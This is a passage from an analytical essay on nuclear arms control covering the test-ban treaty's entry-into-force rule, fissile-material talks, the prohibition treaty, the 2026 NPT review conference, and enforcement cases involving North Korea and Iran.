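Britain also thought the strict condition would lead Pakistan to sign, because the treaty could not bind it before it bound India, and that India would then give way to avoid being alone outside the treaty. George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asia, warned in early June that making India's ratification essential would turn the treaty into an explosive issue in Indian politics, and that the condition was self-defeating if India was unlikely to sign. His prediction proved more accurate than Britain's. Pakistan voted for the treaty in September but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which other governments took to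 mean until India signed.

Removing India, Israel and Pakistan from the list would not have brought the treaty into force. The Swedish and American formulas would also have failed, because the United States and China have never ratified it. Only a condition that named no state, such as Ghose's, would have worked. *30 years later* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) reports that 179 states had ratified the treaty by September 2026, nearly three times the number in Ghose's proposal.

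The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect once any 65 states had ratified it. After enough others had done so, the Clinton administration could tell the US Senate that the treaty was about to take effect and that Americans would lose important posts in its organisation if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved ratification in April 1997. In October 1999 it rejected the test ban. Supporters of the test ban could not use the same argument, because that treaty could not take effect until all 44 listed states, including the United States, had ratified it. A listed state loses nothing under the treaty by waiting, since the others cannot bring it into force without that state.

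### What works without the last nine

The states that signed the treaty set up a provisional organisation in Vienna in November 1996, and it now spends about $140 million a year. Its main achievement is a network that detects explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. More than 90 per cent of the planned 337 facilities are complete, and the network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Signing also creates a legal duty to do nothing contrary to the treaty's object or purpose, which the Arms Control Association notes still applies to Russia.

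There have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty explains only part of this, since the United States had stopped testing in 1992 and the Soviet Union in 1990. Every confirmed test since the treaty opened for signature was by India, Pakistan or North Korea, none of which has signed it. This fits the view that signing restrains states, but the states that most wanted to test also had the most reason not to sign.

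Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in November 2023 changed less than it might have. President Putin said he was matching the American position and would not test unless the United States did first. Russia still operates the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told the newspaper Kommersant (Chernenko, *It Worries Me When States Allow a Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2026). If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to withdraw from it entirely, giving six months' notice and explaining which extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

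On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts rehearsed one in the Namibian desert, looking for signs of a simulated explosion. A dispute between the nuclear powers had already shown why such inspections might be useful. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. His government later accused China of having tested in 2020 and has made the same charge against Russia, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Yet in the week after Trump's announcement, Admiral Richard Correll of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that neither China nor Russia was conducting nuclear tests. Kimball describes the seismic evidence on the alleged Chinese test as inconclusive.

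The monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of one kiloton, about a fifteenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. It often detects smaller ones, but it can't rule out a very small test. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked for an inspection soon after the explosion it suspected, and a team could have gone to China with the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. (China had wanted to require 34 votes and the United States 26. They settled on 30 in August 1996, which infuriated India because other governments had told it that the text could no longer be changed.) But the treaty isn't in force, because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

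Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, reports that most parties at the spring 2026 NPT review conference insisted on keeping support for the test ban in the draft outcome document, despite strong American opposition. He also reports a joint American, British and French statement supporting talks on how to detect tests of any size. Governments could agree on extra measurements or visits at test sites before the treaty takes effect, but these would settle little unless Russia and China took part.

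### Pakistan and the material for bombs

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a state that cannot produce more can build only as many weapons as its existing stock allows. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament adopted a negotiating mandate worked out by the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon. Members disagreed over whether the treaty should cover existing material, so the mandate left them free to raise the question during the talks.

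A negotiating committee met for only a few weeks in 1998, and the members could not agree to revive it the following year. China wanted parallel negotiations on weapons in space, which the United States refused, and in 2004 the United States began to oppose including verification in the treaty. On 29 May 2009 the Conference, with Pakistan's consent, adopted a programme of work that included the negotiations. The Conference still had to agree on a timetable and choose chairs, and Pakistan held up those decisions until the annual session ended. The Conference must adopt a new programme every year, so this one lapsed. Pakistan has opposed negotiations on the 1995 mandate ever since.

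Pakistan argues that a ban on future production would leave India with a permanent advantage. The two countries have similar numbers of warheads, but India has a large amount of plutonium from power reactors, much of it outside safeguards, that it could turn into weapons after a ban. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group also exempted India from its rule against supplying states that do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India can therefore run civilian reactors on imported uranium and keep its own for weapons.

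Whether a ban would harm the weaker side depends on what would happen without one. Suppose one state has enough material for 400 bombs and its rival has enough for 200, and each produces enough for 20 more a year. A ban today would preserve a ratio of two to one. After ten more years the totals would be 600 and 400, a ratio of 1.5 to one, so the weaker state has a reason to wait. But if the stronger state produced enough for 40 bombs a year, the totals after ten years would be 800 and 400. The ratio would be the same as today but the gap would have doubled, so the weaker state would have been better off accepting the ban.

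Pakistan complains that the 2008 exemption lets India produce material for weapons faster. That alone would be a reason to ban production early. Pakistan has a stronger argument about India's existing reactor plutonium, which India would keep under a ban on future production, so Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks. India and the nuclear-weapon states have resisted this. Britain, France, Russia and the United States stopped producing material for weapons decades ago and still have plenty, so a ban limited to future production would barely affect them.

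Pakistan could take part in the negotiations and then refuse to sign. But it may prefer to block the talks because a finished treaty would put it under pressure to join, as India found in 1996 when 158 states voted for the test ban.

Many diplomats suspect that other governments are content to let Pakistan take the blame. China has never formally declared an end to its production of fissile material for weapons and is expanding its arsenal, India continues production while saying it supports negotiations, and Israel has long disliked the proposal. None of them has had to show what terms it would accept. There is some support for this suspicion, because the talks had already failed for over a decade before 2009, when Pakistan was not the main obstacle. Still, the other members agreed to negotiate in 2009, and Pakistan then blocked the negotiations.

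Australia could take the test-ban treaty to the UN General Assembly in 1996 because India had objected at the end of the negotiation, when a text already existed. The same move would not work for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, because Pakistan objects to starting negotiations. The Assembly convened two groups of government experts, in 2014–15 and 2017–18, to study what a treaty might contain, but they had no authority to negotiate it, and Pakistan stayed away from both. The Assembly could open negotiations itself under majority voting. That would probably produce a text, but not one that Pakistan would sign, and India would then have little reason to stop production while Pakistan continued.

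### A treaty that nuclear-armed states could not block

The Assembly took that course with a more ambitious treaty in December 2016, when it voted to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The conference met in New York the following year under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did nearly all the allies that rely on American nuclear protection. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against.

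The treaty prohibits its parties from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from letting another state station them on their territory. It needed ratification by any 50 states to take effect, which it did in January 2021. It now has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, a total of 101 states, which is fewer than voted for the text. Some states that voted in favour, such as Sweden, Switzerland and Iran, have not signed. Voting for a treaty does not oblige a government to join it, so it is easier to get a large majority for the text than a large membership.

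| | Test-ban treaty | Fissile-material treaty | Prohibition treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Consensus in Geneva, then a majority vote in the General Assembly; 44 named states must ratify | Consensus in Geneva | Two-thirds majority; any 50 states must ratify |
| Who was inside | All five nuclear-weapon states, India and Pakistan; Israel as a full member from June 1996 | All nine nuclear-armed states | No nuclear-armed state |
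| What was achieved | A complete text, 179 ratifications and a working monitoring network; not in force | A mandate and expert studies; no negotiated text | In force since 2021 with 75 parties; no nuclear-armed state bound |

The parties held their first review conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026) reports that they agreed on a declaration, which the NPT's parties had failed to do that spring. The declaration called an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines "imperative" and urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command and early-warning systems. They also set up a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations offering money, but put off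 a planned trust fund to help victims and clean up contaminated land. Forty-six other countries attended as observers, but the nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

Supporters expect the treaty to make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, as they believe the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did for those weapons, but do not claim that it can disarm anyone directly. They also say it puts the NPT's disarmament promise into practice. At the review conference, Vietnam and other parties described the treaty and the NPT as complementary, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the meeting had already influenced nuclear powers. She pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and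 that France had extended its compensation law for test victims the same week. The timing is suggestive, but campaigners in both countries had pressed for such measures for decades, and neither measure affects either country's arsenal.

The United States, Britain and France said on the day the treaty was adopted that they never intended to join it. They argued that it ignored the security reasons states have for keeping nuclear weapons, and that it would deepen divisions within the NPT. Critics also consider its inspection rules weak. Parties must keep the safeguards they already have but need not accept the Additional Protocol, and the treaty leaves the details of verifying disarmament for later. Some critics add that public disapproval is more likely to influence the British or French government than the Russian or Chinese government, so a successful campaign might disarm only one side.

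The treaty is shallow for most of its members by the measure that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed, because they had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT. Joining would require a much bigger change from a NATO member, which would have to renounce American nuclear protection, and none has joined. The number of usable warheads has not fallen in response to the treaty. That is a poor result for a disarmament treaty, although its supporters never expected quick effects on governments that reject it. Recent events also give little support to the prediction that it would damage the NPT. The NPT review conferences of 2022 and 2026 both failed, but the first broke down over Russia's war in Ukraine and the second mainly over Iran.

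## Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to strengthen

Governments that want tighter limits on nuclear weapons can also work through the NPT, which binds nearly every state. They can amend its text, accept stricter inspections, tighten nuclear export rules, or agree at a review conference on what the existing articles require. The parties have never amended the treaty. They have tightened inspections and export rules, but left gaps for some states that objected. Their last three review conferences ended without an agreed result.

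### Amending the text

Under Article VIII, any party can propose an amendment, and the three depositaries must call a conference if a third of the parties (now 64 states) ask for one. Approval requires a majority of the parties (now 96 votes), including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that is on the IAEA's Board when the depositaries circulate the proposal. The amendment then needs ratification by a majority that includes the same states, so any of them can vote for it and still block it by failing to ratify it. In the United States, ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

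These conditions give a veto to the states that a serious amendment would burden. A deadline for disarmament would need the votes of all five states that would have to disarm. Brazil has never accepted the Additional Protocol, and making the protocol compulsory would need Brazil's vote whenever Brazil was on the Board, as it usually is.

A conference in January 1991 showed how little a large majority can do under such a rule. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground similarly requires Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union to approve any amendment. A third of its parties forced the conference to consider extending the ban to underground tests. Delegates voted 74 to 2 to let their president continue consultations, with the United States and Britain opposed, and the amendment never came to a vote.

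Even if an amendment passed, some parties would not ratify it, and two versions of the NPT would be in force at once, perhaps for years. At a conference called to consider one amendment, parties could also propose others, including some that would loosen the treaty. Supporters of the NPT have mostly preferred not to amend the text.

### Inspections that a state may decline

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the ceasefire terms obliged Iraq to let them go wherever they wanted.

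The agency had concentrated on the material and places that governments declared. It could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information about where to look. After Iraq, it introduced the extra checks that existing agreements allowed. Other checks needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts, and fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit a wider range of places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also take dust samples, which may reveal enrichment.

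South Korea's case suggests that the protocol can reveal hidden nuclear work. While preparing its first declaration in 2004, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium four years earlier. They had also separated a little plutonium in the 1980s.

The Board could write the protocol but not impose it, because most states had already concluded the only safeguards agreement that Article III requires of them. The 2010 review conference encouraged all parties to adopt the protocol, but called doing so a "sovereign decision" for each of them.

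Brazil and Egypt have given the most detailed reasons for declining. Brazil points out that it and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear plants since 1991 through a joint agency. It also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its plan for a nuclear-powered submarine. Its 2008 defence strategy added that Brazil would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament. Egypt objects to taking on new duties while Israel remains outside the treaty.

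Neither argument suggests that the government is hiding a weapons programme. But because respectable states refuse on principle, a refusal is poor evidence of guilt, which helps states that are hiding something. States that accept the protocol can also stop applying it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but stopped both times and never ratified it.

Exporters can give countries a reason to accept the Additional Protocol. Australia, for example, sells uranium only to countries that have accepted it. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tried to make the protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group decides by consensus, so Brazil and Argentina, which are both members, could each have blocked the rule. The final version allows a regional inspection arrangement like theirs as an interim substitute.

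### Export rules and the exception for India

The suppliers had agreed in 1992 on a much broader condition, under which a non-nuclear-weapon state had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities before it could buy reactors or fuel. The condition covered India, which counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT because it first tested a nuclear device after the treaty's cut-off date.

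In 2005 the United States promised to resume civilian nuclear trade with India, and then asked the group for an exemption. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards and to keep the others for military use. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland resisted at two meetings in August and September 2008. They wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested another bomb. The United States pressed them hard, India's foreign minister restated his country's voluntary moratorium on testing, and they gave way on 6 September. The decision provides for consultation after a test but does not automatically end the exemption.

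The exemption brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but it weakened the penalty for staying out of the NPT. Non-nuclear-weapon states had given up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and India now had access to the same market without doing either. Reversing the exemption would also need consensus, so any one of India's suppliers could block it.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later. China has blocked India, arguing that members must have joined the NPT. Some other governments wanted general criteria for states outside the treaty before admitting any of them. India's supporters say it already follows the group's guidelines. Opponents of India's membership worry that India, once inside, could use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out permanently.

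All the members had the same formal power to refuse in 2008 and in 2016, but six small countries found it hard to keep refusing the United States, while China could refuse with few consequences. China had also agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan despite the 1992 condition, arguing that a deal made before it joined the group covered them. The other suppliers could object but had no way to stop it.

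### Review conferences before 2026

A review conference cannot change the treaty's text, but it can record what all the parties agree the text requires. Of the eleven held since 1975, only those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 produced a final document by consensus (Hartwell and Spilman, *The False Binary*, 2026). The 1995 conference adopted a package of decisions but no review of the treaty's operation.

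Successful presidents of the treaty's review conferences have usually kept the worst disagreements out of the text that needed consensus. In 1985 the parties recorded them in a separate text instead of the declaration. In 2010 the president issued a 122-paragraph review of the past five years that noted where the parties disagreed, and the parties adopted only an action plan by consensus.

The 2010 document also promised a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Global Issues' *U.N. Nuke Meet Ends with Good Intentions and Empty Promises* (2010) quoted a disarmament lawyer who called this promise the meeting's one concrete achievement and the issue make-or-break. In November 2012, the United States announced that the conference would not take place. At the 2015 review, Arab states wanted a firm date, and the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the final document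 over that demand. Israel was outside the treaty and could not vote, but the consensus rule let its allies protect its interests. In 2018 the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted to hold an annual conference on the zone. Israel and the United States have stayed away.

In 2022 Russia was the only state to reject the review conference's final document, over its references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied. The Ploughshares Monitor's *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022) calls this account accurate but incomplete, because deep divisions had prevented even modest progress from the start.

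### Five drafts in 2026

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, presided over the 2026 conference and tried to leave more time for bargaining by circulating a full draft on 6 May, in the second week of four. In 2022 a full draft had appeared only in the final week. Delegations responded with many amendments that restated their national positions, Elbahtimy reports from New York in *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). When Viet invited comments on the third version from start to finish, two full sessions were not enough to get through the preamble. Each government cares strongly about a few paragraphs and little about the rest, so it can trade concessions only by considering the whole text. Viet moved the talks behind closed doors the day after those sessions.

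| Version | Circulated | Length (paragraphs exclude the preamble) | Some of the contents and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Zero | 6 May | 91 paragraphs, 13 pages | Urgency of disarmament; no first use of nuclear weapons; a successor to New START |
| Rev. 1 | 13 May | 14 pages | Some delegations' suggestions added |
| Rev. 2 | 17 May | 93 paragraphs | Regret over New START; human control of nuclear weapons; a diplomatic solution with Iran |
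| Rev. 3 | 20 May | 45 paragraphs | Those three passages dropped; a tougher sentence on Iran; sessions for questioning each nuclear-weapon state |
| Rev. 4 | 21 May | 8 pages | North Korea, nuclear sharing and the Zaporizhzhia safety principles dropped; questioning sessions weakened; Iran paragraph left in brackets |

In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) judges the sessions for questioning the nuclear-weapon states to be the most concrete proposal in Rev. 3. Each of the five states would have had to discuss its report on its nuclear forces and policies at every review conference, with questions collected in advance. Rev. 4 limited these discussions to the next review cycle, in a "private plenary", and dropped the word "interactive".

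*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, although they disagreed about much else. The only request to them in the final version was for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control discussions.

Only one paragraph in Rev. 4 was still in brackets, which meant that delegations had not agreed on it. It expressed concern about breaches of safeguards agreements and ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Article II already forbids this while Iran remains a party. "Never" arguably goes further, because a state that leaves under Article X is no longer bound by Article II. But the dispute was mainly over naming one country. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the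 United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

### A president who did not ask the question

The president of a review conference normally puts the final draft to the parties on the last day. On 22 May Viet announced that the parties could not agree and that he would not put the draft to them. He told reporters that no state had blocked consensus, because he had seen that there was no consensus to block, and that he had wanted to stay neutral.

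*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that by not formally proposing a text, Viet gave up the chance to make objectors reject it publicly. Iran would have had to do so if the text included the sentence on Iran, and the United States would have had to if it did not. Viet's decision spared them both, and *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026), a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that some delegations thanked him for not deepening the divisions.

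If presidents regularly do this, governments will find it even easier to block a text. But public exposure did not change Russia's position in 2022, and Iran and the United States had both defended their positions openly for four weeks. Blocking the text would also have drawn less blame, because so much had been removed from it that many of the treaty's usual supporters had become indifferent to it. Chatham House thinks other disputes might have prevented agreement anyway, including South Korea's objection that the text did not mention North Korea.

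The parties could not agree on smaller matters either. The Netherlands, speaking for itself and thirty other countries, proposed holding the next review conference in 2030 after two preparatory meetings instead of three. It also suggested strict time limits and a permanent bureau of chairs, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The transcript for the following morning, United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), records that Viet found no consensus for the Dutch timetable. The parties kept to the usual pattern of three preparatory meetings, with a conference in 2031. That afternoon, the American attempt to save the section on improving the review process also failed.

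### The vote that the rules allow

The rules of procedure require states to make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance. If a matter still comes to a vote, the president must delay the vote for 48 hours and keep looking for agreement. After that, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text, provided they are also a majority of those taking part. About 130 states took part in 2026, so 87 votes would have been enough even if all of them had voted.

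Timing was one obstacle to a vote. Delegations received Rev. 4 around midnight before the last day, so a 48-hour delay would have run past the end of the conference. But a president who wanted a vote could have planned for one, and no president has ever done so for a final document.

The main reason is that outvoting the nuclear-weapon states would not give the majority what it wants. Most non-nuclear-weapon states already vote for disarmament resolutions in the General Assembly every autumn, and the nuclear-weapon states disregard them. A review conference's final document has no more legal force than those resolutions, but it is useful because the United States, Russia and China have accepted the same words as everyone else, and other states can hold them to those words later. If the five nuclear-weapon states lost a vote on the document, they would not have accepted any of it. As Maggi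 and Morelli's model suggests, a majority decision achieves little when the outvoted states are the ones that have to act.

Nearly every government can also imagine losing a vote. The nuclear-weapon states and their allies would probably lose on disarmament, and Iran might have lost on safeguards. The Acronym Institute records that the non-aligned countries asked for consensus in 1995, when a majority seemed ready to extend the treaty against the wishes of many of them. These governments therefore share an interest in leaving the voting rule unused.

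### The quarrel over Article VI

For many non-nuclear-weapon states, the deletions of 2026 confirmed an old complaint that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain. In 2000 the five agreed to an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, along with thirteen practical steps. One step was to preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. One of the 2026 deletions was the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely, which appeared in Draft Zero but not in Rev. 4.

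The nuclear-weapon states reply that the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. They also say that disarmament depends on security and that Article VI sets no timetable. The reductions were a stronger argument twenty years ago. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) notes that they have stagnated over the past decade and that all five states are modernising their forces. The second point is a fair reading of the text, but it does not answer Kimball's charge that no talks are under way.

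The five also disagree about who should negotiate with whom. At the conference the United States called for talks among all five and criticised China's build-up. China replied that the United States, which it said had the largest arsenal, was trying to shift responsibility, although SIPRI estimates that Russia has more warheads. Russia and China urged the United States to consider Russia's offer to observe New START's limits for another year. Each government can therefore point to an offer that another declined, which makes it hard to show that any one of them is acting in bad faith.

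Courts are unlikely to settle the dispute over disarmament. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not consent. In 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without ruling on disarmament. The judges split eight to eight in Britain's case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

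The grievance over disarmament has not led states to build bombs in protest. Non-nuclear-weapon states have their own reasons for wanting their neighbours to stay unarmed, and the treaty does not make their promise to forgo nuclear weapons conditional on disarmament. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British research group BASIC, raises the concern that governments increasingly treat non-proliferation and disarmament as separate obligations. The grievance does more to prevent new commitments than to undo old ones. Brazil's condition for accepting stricter inspections is the clearest example. A nuclear-weapon state's record on disarmament therefore makes it harder for that state to secure better inspections, even though they would make many other states safer.

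### What a failed conference costs

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", but inspectors kept visiting nuclear plants under the treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, pointed out that every legal obligation remained in place, though she urged the parties to take the failures very seriously.

Some analysts have long thought that final documents matter less than diplomats believe. Hartwell and Spilman cite observers who found little correlation between what the parties agreed and what followed, and others who argue that a weak text can do harm by hiding disagreement. The record partly supports them. France, China and South Africa joined the treaty soon after the 1990 conference failed, and the treaty became permanent in 1995. North Korea announced its withdrawal less than three years after the 2000 conference succeeded.

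Elbahtimy calls this view "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty's strength comes from its political authority and its members' continued investment in it, and that both are declining. Wan similarly fears that the NPT could fade into irrelevance even if no other state leaves. He concedes that an agreed document would not have addressed the fundamental problems. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment describes the treaty as bent but not broken.

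Past recoveries offer only limited reassurance, because the parties had never before failed to agree three times in a row. But the disputes that prevented a document are also weakening the treaty's authority, and they would have continued even if the parties had adopted Rev. 4, which left most of them out. The definite losses from not adopting a document are smaller. The questioning sessions will not have the parties' joint backing in 2031, and the most recent disarmament commitments that all parties accepted date from 2010.

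Reform proposals since May mostly try to keep the next conference away from wars. Chatham House argues that a body that works by consensus cannot judge active crises. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) says review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Keeping these issues out would have removed the immediate cause of failure in 2015, 2022 and 2026, but it would also require some parties to give up a great deal. Arab states could no longer use the conference to press for what they were promised in 1995, and a conference that could not discuss a safeguards breach would omit one of the treaty's main subjects.

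Other proposals need fewer states to agree. Chatham House wants the five nuclear-weapon states to revive their stalled talks on reducing nuclear risks and to take up the ideas on transparency from the failed drafts. Any of the five could answer questions about its arsenal without waiting for the other four. Kimball proposes that all five freeze their long-range missile launchers and bombers at current numbers, with verification. This would not require a review conference, but China would have to stop expanding its forces while the United States and Russia kept much larger arsenals.

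## Enforcement and withdrawal

The NPT has no article on punishment. When a state appears to have violated the treaty, the case goes to the IAEA, where no single state can block a decision, and then to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto one. The suspected state can also leave the treaty while the case is still open, as North Korea did and as some Iranian politicians want Iran to do.

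### From a dust sample to a Security Council vote

A case usually starts with measurements that don't match what a government has declared. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA it had separated plutonium only once, but samples from its equipment suggested it had done so several times. In Iran, inspectors found traces of uranium at places the government had not declared, and spent years asking how the uranium got there. If the answers are inadequate, the agency's director general reports to the Board of Governors. No state can veto the report, though the suspected state can make it less informative by keeping inspectors out.

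The Board then decides by majority whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute requires it to report a breach to the Security Council, but in practice the majority also chooses when to do so. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but reported it only in September 2026, after putting it off three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*. The Board cannot impose sanctions, but it can cut off the agency's technical help and recommend that the General Conference, where every member state votes, suspend the offender's membership privileges.

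The UN Security Council can order a state to comply and impose sanctions if nine members vote in favor and no permanent member vetoes. After the IAEA Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2011 the Board reported Syria for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China opposed any action, and the Council took none.

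| Step | Who decides | Can one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting unexplained findings | The IAEA's director general | No, but the suspected state can refuse access |
| Finding a breach | IAEA Board, by majority | No |
| Reporting it to the Security Council | IAEA Board, by majority | No |
| Imposing UN sanctions or authorising force | Security Council | Any permanent member |
| Lifting UN sanctions that have no end date | Security Council | Any permanent member |
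| Leaving the NPT | The departing state | No |

### North Korea gives notice twice

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council, which passed a resolution that only called on North Korea to reconsider. China did not want sanctions and abstained. The United States opened direct talks, and on 11 June, a day before the three months' notice ran out, North Korea suspended its withdrawal.

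The United States and North Korea reached a deal in October 1994, after a crisis in which Washington considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea froze the reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA supervision. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until much of the first new reactor was complete. The deal was quicker to conclude because it needed no vote in the Security Council or among the NPT's parties, but it left the original violation unresolved.

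The deal collapsed in 2002. The United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

Other governments objected that Article X does not allow a state to pause a notice and resume it ten years later. If they were right, North Korea needed to give a new three months' notice, which would have delayed its exit only until April. The parties have never settled whether it left, because accepting the withdrawal would suggest that a state can break the treaty and then leave without penalty, while rejecting it would mean counting a country with dozens of warheads as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Presidents of review conferences have avoided the question by keeping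 North Korea's nameplate out of sight.

The Security Council can bind a UN member whether or not it belongs to the NPT, so North Korea's legal status matters less than it might. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, but the Council adopted no resolution on the country until July 2006. That resolution, a response to missile launches, restricted missile-related trade with North Korea and urged it to return to the treaty. After North Korea tested a nuclear device that October, the Council voted unanimously to impose wider sanctions and demand that North Korea return. Further unanimous resolutions, the last in December 2017, banned the country's coal exports and capped its oil imports.

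In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal in the UN Security Council to tighten sanctions on North Korea after a series of missile tests. The existing sanctions stayed in place because they have no end date, and the United States could veto any resolution to lift them. But the panel of experts that investigated violations needed the Council to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed a month later. Both vetoes had the same result as if the Council had done nothing. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN authority and neither Russia nor China takes part.

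### How the Iran deal reversed the veto

The Council imposed its sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Among other things, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, while a weapon needs about 90 per cent. In exchange, the Council's Resolution 2231 ended the earlier sanctions.

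This exchange exposed the Western governments to a risk. If Iran broke the deal after the sanctions ended, restoring them would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators therefore wrote a "snapback" clause into the deal and the resolution:

1. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.
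3. If it did not adopt one, the old sanctions returned automatically.

The Council would therefore vote on whether to keep the sanctions relief, not on whether to impose sanctions. If France voted against keeping the relief, the sanctions would return even if the other fourteen members voted for it. Russia and China could vote to keep the relief, but they could not protect Iran from another permanent member's veto.

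Russia and China gave up less by agreeing to the snapback clause than it may seem. Without a deal, the United States could have kept the sanctions in force for as long as it wanted by vetoing their removal. The clause, which was due to expire after ten years, let Russia and China obtain relief for Iran that they could not have obtained alone.

The snapback clause did not make clear which states could use it. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected the claim, and its president took no action on it.

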